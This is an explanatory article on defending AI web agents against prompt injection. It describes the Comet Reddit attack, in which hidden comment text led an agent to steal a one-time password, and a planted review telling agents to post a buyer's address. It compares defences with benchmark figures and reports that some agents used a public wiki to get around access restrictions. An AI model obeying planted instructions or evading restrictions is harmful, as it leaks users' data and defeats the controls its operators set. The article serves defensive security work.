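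Few reference sites are static. A cookery site may have comments under each recipe, and advertisements bring in text from companies the owner has never dealt with. Almost anyone can edit Wikipedia, and OpenAI says an early attack could be as simple as adding instructions for AI agents to an article.

Operators also need to test whether an agent can write to an allowed site, because it may be able to write where they believe it can only read. In September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that some of its agents with restricted web access had used a public wiki to coordinate, according to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* (2026).

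### A Reddit comment that could take over an account

*Agentic Browser Security* (Chaikin and Sahib, August 2025) showed that one Reddit comment could let an attacker take over a stranger's account at Perplexity, which makes the Comet browser. Chaikin and Sahib work for Perplexity's rival Brave, but they published the steps and a recording.

The comment contained instructions behind a spoiler tag, which hides text until a reader clicks on it. In the demonstration, a user opened the discussion and asked Comet for a summary. Comet's agent read the hidden instructions and followed them without any further action by the user. It looked up the user's email address on Perplexity's site, had Perplexity send a one-time password, and read the password in the user's Gmail. It then posted the address and the password as a reply to the original comment, where the attacker could read them and log in.

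The agent visited only Reddit, Perplexity and Gmail, all legitimate sites. A Comet user might well put all three on an allowlist, which would then have permitted every step. The attacker used Reddit both to deliver instructions to the agent and to collect the stolen data, so they didn't need a server or even a second website.

A list for that one task could have stopped the attack at either of two points, because summarising a Reddit discussion requires neither access to Gmail nor posting on Reddit. Chrome's full design for origin sets could set both limits by putting Reddit on the read-only list and leaving Gmail off altogether. Chaikin and Sahib likewise ask why a browser should be able to open someone's email to summarise a discussion.

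Perplexity received the report on 25 July and made a first fix two days later, but Brave found it incomplete. By 13 August the attack appeared to fail. After publishing the details on 20 August, Brave tested again and found that Perplexity still hadn't fully blocked attacks of this kind.

### Starting an attack and finishing it

One demonstration can't show how often agents obey such comments. *WASP* (Evtimov, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark presented at the NeurIPS conference, measured this on working copies of two sites, the code host GitLab and a Reddit-like forum. Earlier tests had often given the attacker control of a whole web page. Evtimov and colleagues thought this unrealistic, partly because many agents have allowlists or blocklists, and because someone who controls a shop's checkout page can collect card numbers without deceiving an agent. Their attacker could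 only do what an ordinary user can, such as open an issue or post a comment.

The attacker had 21 goals, 12 on GitLab and 9 on the forum, such as deleting the user's project, gaining access to it, or changing the email address on the user's account. The user had asked for something simple, such as a thumbs-up on an issue. Each goal was tested with two user requests and two ways of presenting the planted text, for a total of 84 tests.

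Each test had two results. A language model read the agent's reasoning and actions and judged whether the attack had diverted the agent from the user's request. Ordinary code then checked whether the attacker had achieved their goal, for instance whether the project still existed.

| Model | Defence | Agent diverted | Attacker's goal achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, reading page text | None | 32.1% | 1.2% |
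| GPT-4o, reading page text | Warning in the prompt | 16.7% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Training to give web content low priority | 53.6% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | None | 53.6% | 3.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Warning in the prompt | 50.0% | 3.6% |
| o1 | Training to give web content low priority | 85.7% | 16.7% |

Attackers could often start an attack but seldom finish it. Evtimov and colleagues reviewed GPT-4o's actions manually and found that it sometimes returned to the user's request, but often clicked on irrelevant parts of the page while its reasoning still favoured the attacker. They call this "security through incompetence" and expect it to disappear as agents improve.

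The comparison between models only partly supports the researchers' view that the gap between them comes from skill. The agent based on o1 finished about 19% of the attacks that diverted it (14 of 72), and the one based on GPT-4o finished about 4% (1 of 27). Yet the two were almost equally good at ordinary tasks without an attack, completing 21% and 19%. The o1 agent also kept a record of its recent steps, which the GPT-4o agent lacked. An agent that forgets what it has just read will struggle to carry out long instructions, including an attacker's, so memory may explain some of the gap. Whether the GPT-4o agent was protected by a lack of skill or of memory, the protection was temporary, because agents now have both.

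A domain allowlist containing only GitLab or only the forum would stop 5 of the benchmark's 21 goals, because those 5 require the agent to open an address on the attacker's own domain. The agent can carry out the other 16 without leaving the permitted site. One of them changes a project's settings so that GitLab's own server contacts the attacker, which an allowlist in the agent's browser could not block. The researchers chose the goals to cover many kinds of harm, so these figures don't estimate the share of real attacks an allowlist would stop, but they show how much an attacker can do inside one permitted site.

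### Success rates for newer models

Models have become much better at ignoring planted instructions. The published figures come from different tests, mostly run by the models' developers, so they can't be compared directly with one another or with WASP's.

*It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents*, presented at the ICML conference in 2026, tested six models on realistic jobs such as managing email. Planted instructions redirected them in 25% of tasks on average, ranging from 13% for GPT-5 to 43% for DeepSeek-R1. Among newer models, Anthropic's have the most detailed published results.

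| Model | Test | Attempts allowed | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Browser, improved safeguards | 100 per environment | 1.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding | 200 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, no safeguards | 1 | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, no safeguards | 200 | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, with safeguards | 200 | 57.1% |
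| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan's general test | 15 | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan's general test | 15 | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Browser, 129 scenarios | Not stated | 0% |

The figures for Opus 4.5 come from Anthropic, which measured 8.0% for the same model without safeguards. VentureBeat reported the figures for Opus 4.6 in February 2026, and The Decoder reported those for Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

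The results for Opus 4.6 depended heavily on the setting and the attacker's persistence. If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of working, at least one of 10 attempts would succeed about 86% of the time, and at least one of 200 almost always. VentureBeat gives a lower figure of 78.6% for 200 attempts, so the model probably resisted consistently in some scenarios and failed quickly in others. An attacker who can keep posting comments will look for the scenarios where it fails quickly.

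Opus 5 did far better, and Anthropic reported that its resistance to planted instructions improved most in coding, computer use and browser use. A rate of 0% in 129 scenarios is compatible with a true rate of up to about 2.3% at 95% confidence, if the scenarios resemble real attacks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, released that September, describes the model as similar to or better than Opus 5 on every prompt injection test it reports, but more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions.

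Low attack success rates matter more on public sites because many agents may read a single planted comment. If 10,000 agents summarise a popular discussion and 0.1% of them obey the comment, the attacker has ten victims. Some products advertise that they catch 95% of attacks, which Willison considers a failing grade in web security. OpenAI wrote in December 2025 that prompt injection was unlikely ever to be fully solved. The results for Opus 5 make that view look more pessimistic now, but they don't refute it, since attackers will also improve. OpenAI's automated attacker, a model that practises on a simulated agent and learns from its failures, found attacks that unfold over tens or even hundreds of steps.

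### How much a list still helps

An allowlist still reduces the number of possible attackers and the number of places they can send stolen data. The size of the reduction depends mostly on how open the most open site on the list is.

A personnel agent might be allowed to visit only its company's internal handbook and a government tax site. This allowlist narrows the likely attackers from anyone who can put up a web page to the company's 2,000 employees, whom the company can identify and dismiss. If somebody then adds Reddit so that the agent can look up what other firms pay, anyone with a free Reddit account can post text that the agent might read, and the choice of the other two sites no longer does much to keep attackers out.

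Even then, the list limits what an attacker can do. Attackers who run their own site control the whole page and can show agents a different version from the one people see, while on Reddit they can only post comments, which moderators may delete. They also have to get the comment into a discussion that the agent will read, which is easy if the agent reads every new issue in a public project and hard if it occasionally looks up an old answer. Unless the list includes them, the agent also can't visit sites like those Zscaler found, which used hidden text to try to make agents send cryptocurrency.

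An allowlist's benefit multiplies with the model's own resistance to planted instructions. Suppose an agent on the open web would meet 1,000 such instructions a year and obey 0.5% of them, for five successful attacks. If the list keeps it away from 95% of those instructions, the expected number falls to one every four years. But if half the instructions are on a forum that the list has to include, the agent will still obey at least two or three a year. Attackers can also move to allowed sites. Vendors publish their default lists, so anyone who wants to reach coding agents can see that GitHub and npm are good places to plant text.

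Limiting where agents can send data has a better record than limiting what they read. Willison collected dozens of attacks that stole data from AI products, and reports that vendors promptly fixed almost all of them, usually by closing the route through which the data left. An allowlist closes such routes well when none of its sites lets outsiders see what the agent writes. The agent can then read widely, because a planted instruction can't make it send data to outsiders, although the instruction can still cause unwanted actions in the user's accounts.

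The bow tie buyer's action list already does most of this, since it rules out posting reviews and fixes the delivery address. If the order form has a box for a gift message, the list should also require the agent to leave it empty. Unless the browser hides strangers' text from the model, any customer can still use a review to try to persuade the agent to buy the wrong tie.

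## Separating trusted from untrusted content within a page

A browser turns each page it loads into a tree, the Document Object Model (DOM). Every heading, button and paragraph is an element in the tree. Each element sits inside a larger one, up to a single root that holds the whole page. Part of a product page at bowties.example might look like this:

```
page
├─ menu
│   └─ link "Account settings"
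├─ product
│   ├─ heading "Green silk bow tie"
│   └─ button "Add to basket"
└─ section "Customer reviews"
    └─ review
        ├─ text written by a customer
        └─ button "Reply"
```

A domain list can only allow or block the whole page. Chrome's origin sets can hide a frame from another site, but they can't separate the shop's customer reviews from its own buttons, because both come from the same origin. The page's tree shows where the reviews begin and end, so a defence that reads it can set one rule for the reviews and another for the rest of the page.

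Such rules often use selectors, which are short patterns that match elements by type, class name or other attributes. If the shop's developers give every review the class "review-text", one selector matches all the reviews on the site, including future ones.

### Replacing strangers' text with placeholders

In *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees*, Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues (2026) use selectors to keep strangers' text away from the agent. Before the agent sees a page, their software replaces each element the selectors mark with a placeholder such as "id: review:3". The agent still sees the menu, the product's name and the buttons, so it can navigate the site as usual.

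When a task depends on the hidden text, the agent sends a question to a separate, quarantined model, specifying the element to read and the type of answer: yes or no, a whole number, a decimal number, a date, or one option from a list. The quarantined model reads the review, and the software passes on its answer only if it fits that type. The agent can therefore learn whether a reviewer says the tie faded, but the answer can't contain an instruction to post the user's address.

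Nikolić and colleagues assume an attacker whose text reaches the quarantined model can fully control its answers. The defence therefore depends on limiting how much information each answer can carry. The agent can ask at most five questions about an element during a task, and a list of options can have at most ten entries. Five answers from lists of ten allow 10⁵ = 100,000 combinations, which is about 17 bits, or two characters of text. A numeric answer can carry more information, but only within a range the agent sets in advance.

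The researchers built ten test sites, including a bank, a webmail service and a shop, and wrote ten tasks for each. Half of the 100 tasks required reading text written by strangers. Agents based on three models completed about as many tasks with masking as without it, at 1.05 to 1.84 times the cost. About 15% of the tasks cost less with masking, perhaps because the agent had less to look through.

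Real sites are less tidy, so the researchers also tried 41 kinds of GitLab task from WebArena, a benchmark that tests agents on working copies of websites. Four of the 41 needed free text, such as the name of a project's most active contributor, which none of the fixed types can return. For these, the agent could request a text answer that the user had to approve first. This restored the agent's full performance but brought back approval prompts, which users often accept without checking them carefully.

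WASP's original attacks no longer worked on recent models, so Nikolić and colleagues strengthened the 12 that target GitLab. They changed the user's request so that the agent had to read the issue containing the planted text, gave the issues less suspicious titles, and had another model rewrite attacks that failed. An agent based on Claude Sonnet 4 carried out 17% of the attacks with no defence, 8% with a warning in its prompt, and none with masking. The last result is expected, since masking kept the attackers' text from reaching the agent.

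### Honest owners and correct labels

Masking hides only what strangers write, so it does not protect an agent from a dishonest site owner. A counterfeit shop could put instructions for agents in its own product descriptions, and the agent would read them. Nikolić and colleagues suggest combining masking with an allowlist of trusted domains and using less certain defences elsewhere.

The security guarantee also requires a correct label on every element. The researchers labelled GitLab, Booking.com and Reddit by hand and needed 15 to 30 selectors for each. They cite an estimate that half of all internet traffic goes to 3,000 domains, which would take 45,000 to 90,000 selectors to label at the same rate. That is a lot of work for one browser company, but if site owners labelled their own sites, each would need to write only 15 to 30.

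Keeping the labels correct may be harder than writing them. The selectors form a blocklist, because the agent sees everything they don't match. If the shop redesigns its pages and renames the "review-text" class, the old selector matches nothing and the agent sees the reviews again. Users probably won't complain, because the agent will work at least as well as before. An allowlist could hide every element that the owner hasn't marked as safe, but it might then hide the "Add to basket" button if the owner forgot to label it.

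Nikolić and colleagues tested the effect of one labelling mistake by leaving unmasked the issue descriptions where the attackers had planted their text. Attack success rose from zero to 6%, compared with 17% for an undefended agent. The agent's prompt still warned it about malicious content, which may have helped. The effect was mild in this test, but once the descriptions were mislabelled, the agent again had to rely on its own judgement.

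A model can also write the selectors. The researchers first replaced all the text on a page with a note of its length, so that planted instructions couldn't influence the labelling. Working from the structure alone, the model found every kind of untrusted element on Reddit. It missed about 7% of the kinds on Booking.com and 10% on GitLab, and also marked some of the sites' own content as untrusted. These are good results for a first draft of the labels, but one missed kind of element is enough for an attacker.

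### Disabling elements outside the task

*Prismata*, also published in July 2026, describes a defence that needs no labels from site owners and limits what the agent can click as well as what it can read.

For each button, link and form field, Prismata traces the path through the tree from the root to that element. The path to the shop's account settings runs from the page to the menu to the link. A model receives only this path and the user's request, and decides whether the task needs the element. Someone buying a tie doesn't need to change account settings, so Prismata disables the link. A planted instruction in a review can't affect the decision because the review isn't on the path.

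Some paths pass through strangers' content. For example, a reviewer's name, which the reviewer chose, may link to a profile page. Prismata therefore has a second check that moves down the path one level at a time and sets each element's label before looking at the next. When it reaches the heading "Customer reviews", it can label everything below as customers' content without reading any of it. No element can be more trusted than the one that contains it, a rule based on a 1977 model of computer integrity by K. J. Biba.

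The stricter of the two decisions applies. Prismata removes strangers' content that the task doesn't need and makes the rest read-only. If the agent tries to click a disabled element, ordinary code rejects the action.

The second check depends on finding a warning sign, such as a heading or a class name, before the untrusted material. To find out how often real pages have one, the researchers examined 5,664 pages, half from popular websites and half from recorded browsing tasks. Language models labelled the content and found 90,408 paths to untrusted material. Only 1,086 of these paths (1.2%) contained an element that an agent could click or fill in, and all but 94 of those had a warning sign before the untrusted material.

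Of the remaining 94, 79 were ordinary links. The researchers consider these low-risk because following a link within a site shouldn't change anything, which leaves 15 serious cases. Some sites break that rule, however, so 94 is the safer figure. That is about 0.1% of the paths, but the share of attacks that would succeed could be higher, because attackers choose where to write and many of them could use the same exposed button on a popular site.

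### How well Prismata worked

The main experiment used three kinds of malicious pop-up on WebArena's sites: offers of a shortcut, notices that the task was complete, and commands to ignore the agent's instructions. On average, Prismata reduced attack success from 85.5% to 0.7%. Agents under attack completed 23.0% of their tasks with Prismata, compared with 4.5% without it. When there was no attack, Prismata lowered task success from 29.9% to 26.6%, a drop of about one-ninth.

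These attacks are a narrow test. All three pop-ups tried to lead the agent to a malicious website, and an attack counted as successful if the agent interacted with the pop-up. A domain allowlist could still have blocked the malicious site after the agent clicked. Prismata's particular strength should be stopping misuse of a permitted site's own features, but there is little evidence for this. In a small trial with WASP, an attack that tried to change the email address on the user's account succeeded once in 42 attempts without Prismata and never with it.

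The researchers also tried attacks adapted to the defence on 20 tasks, and none succeeded. But Prismata handles only text, so instructions inside an image could still affect an agent that looks at screenshots, although masking also covers images that have the right labels.

Prismata's labels can also be wrong. A human expert spent about an hour on each of 20 pages deciding which elements to allow, and the researchers compared those choices with the choices of six models. The expert agreed with 98.7% of the elements that the most cautious model allowed. On a page with 200 permitted elements, the expert would have blocked two or three of them. Prismata also raised the cost of a 20-task run from $1.11 to $1.62, even though reusing earlier answers for pages with the same layout saved about $2.92.

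### Rules for requests

A click matters mostly because of the request the browser then sends to the site, so *ceLLMate* (Meng, Feng and colleagues, 2025) applies its rules to requests. An "agent sitemap" names each important kind of request, such as ViewCart or PlaceOrder, and a browser extension checks the agent's requests against a policy that uses those names. The check doesn't depend on which button the agent clicked or where the button was on the screen.

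In one example, an agent may place an Amazon order only if the total is at most $50. The order request doesn't include the total, so the extension reads it from the checkout page and stores it. The policy can also limit the number of orders, so that an agent can't get around the $50 limit by placing two $49 orders. A language model chooses policies from a prepared set after reading only the user's request, and the user confirms the choice. In tests, the models chose the right set of policies for at least 94% of tasks in each category.

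Meng and colleagues tested ceLLMate's enforcement with scripts that carried out WASP's 12 GitLab attacks directly, as if the attacker already fully controlled the agent. The policy allowed the agent only to read and write issues, and ceLLMate blocked all 12. Page navigation took 7.25% to 15% longer with ceLLMate. Every attack needed a forbidden action, so the test shows that the enforcement works but not how much harm an attacker could do with permitted actions. For example, an agent allowed to comment on an issue can still put private data in the comment.

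The main drawback is the work each site requires. Meng and colleagues wrote a sitemap by hand for 51 of GitLab's project functions. Someone also has to write the policies and update the sitemap when the site changes. They hope that site owners will do this, much as they already write Content Security Policies. If the owner forgets a request, the user has only the protection they had before, and experience with Content Security Policies suggests that owners will forget some.

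### Programs written before the agent reads the page

*Web Agents Should Adopt the Compile-and-Execute Paradigm* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2026) proposes that agents run prewritten programs instead of choosing clicks. Each site would have a typed interface, a set of documented operations such as "search products" and "place order", with fixed kinds of input and output. A model would write the complete program from the user's request and the interface's documentation before reading anything from the live site. The program might search for green bow ties under £60, sort them by rating and order the first. A review could affect which tie comes first, but it couldn't add a step that posts the user's address.

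The researchers examined 860 WebArena tasks and concluded that programs written in advance could handle all of them. For 81% of the tasks, no model would need to read the site's content while the program ran. The researchers judged the tasks without running an agent and assumed that every site had a complete interface. The interface for WebArena's forum has only 16 operations, enough for 33% of the forum's 129 tasks.

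A fixed program also handles unexpected situations badly. If the user types "furnture", the program may search for exactly that, find nothing and stop. An ordinary agent would probably notice the spelling mistake and try again.

In November 2026, Chow, Zhu and colleagues built a working version called Baya, described in *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm*. They wrote interfaces by hand for four WebArena sites and used browser automation for whatever the interfaces didn't cover. Averaged over three models, Baya completed 77.8% of 581 tasks, against 55.1% for an ordinary browser agent. On GitLab with Claude Sonnet 4.6, Baya completed 92.9% and an agent with Untrusted Content Masking 75.3%. Baya cost an average of $0.70 per task and masking $4.01, but Baya's figure excludes the labour of building the interfaces.

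No WASP attack succeeded against either defence. Planted text often diverted the undefended agents in this study, but they almost never completed an attacker's goal either. WASP's standard attacks are now too weak to show which defence is safer.

| Defence | What it limits | Work for each site | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain allowlist | Which sites the agent reaches | One entry, or a few | Misuse anything on a permitted site |
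| Untrusted Content Masking | What the agent reads | 15 to 30 selectors | Give false answers about hidden text |
| Prismata | What the agent reads and clicks | None | Misuse elements that the task needs |
| ceLLMate | Which requests the browser sends | 51 sitemap entries for GitLab projects, plus policies | Misuse permitted requests |
| Typed interface | Which operations the program contains | Every operation that tasks might need | Feed false data to the program |

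Prismata is the only page-level defence here that can work today on an obscure shop's website with no advance preparation. A company whose agent uses the same three sites every day could reasonably pay for the preparation the other defences need, such as a sitemap or a typed interface.

### One malicious review, several defences

Suppose a user asks an agent to buy the best-reviewed green bow tie at bowties.example. An attacker has posted a review there that tells AI agents to confirm the order by replying with the buyer's home address.

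A domain allowlist alone doesn't help, because the shop is on the list. If the agent follows the instruction, it clicks "Reply" and types the address, which the attacker then reads on the shop's own page.

With masking, the agent receives placeholders in place of the reviews. It queries the quarantined model about whether each review is positive and receives a yes or a no. An attacker who plants a request for an address in a review can cause a false yes for that review, but the request never reaches the agent.

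Prismata instead leaves the reviews readable because the task depends on them, so the attacker's instruction may well mislead the agent. But replying to a review isn't part of buying a tie, so Prismata disables the "Reply" button and the form behind it. The agent can still use the checkout, which is a problem if the attacker can exploit one of its fields.

Using masking and element limits together would protect the user from some mistakes in either. If a missing label exposed the review, the "Reply" button would still be disabled. If Prismata wrongly left the button enabled, the agent would have no instruction to click it. However, an unusual page layout could cause both defences to fail together.

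### When the review is simply false

The attacker could instead leave out the instruction and write that a polyester tie is pure silk. The user asked for the best-reviewed tie, so the agent has to consider reviews, and none of these defences can rule out the false review's influence. Prismata leaves fake reviews to the sites that publish them, and Piet and colleagues also treat ordinary misleading content as outside the scope of their defence.

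Masking can still limit the influence of one review, because the quarantined model reads each review separately. A line telling it to report every review as positive affects only the answer about the review that contains it. Suppose 18 of 20 reviews of the silk tie are positive, and 14 of 20 reviews of the polyester tie. To give the polyester tie the higher share, an attacker who adds k fake positive reviews needs

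(14 + k) / (20 + k) > 18 / 20,

which requires at least 41 fakes. If one model read all the reviews together, a single planted instruction might be enough.

This protection is weak for products with few reviews. A newly listed tie with one fake review has a perfect score, so the agent should also require a minimum number of reviews. But an attacker with hundreds of accounts can meet any reasonable minimum, and only the shop can see whether those accounts were all created on the same afternoon.

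Choosing among hidden items carries a similar risk. In an example from Nikolić and colleagues, a user asks the agent to invite a coworker to a GitLab project called "dotfiles". The agent can't read the project names, so it has the quarantined model check each one and acts on the first match. If the model wrongly reports an attacker's project as a match, the agent could invite the coworker to that project instead. The researchers suggest checking all the candidates and treating more than one match as a sign of tampering.

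At the bow tie shop, the action list's spending limit caps the loss from a wrong choice. If a fake review misleads the agent, it costs the user at most £60 for polyester ties that they may be able to return.
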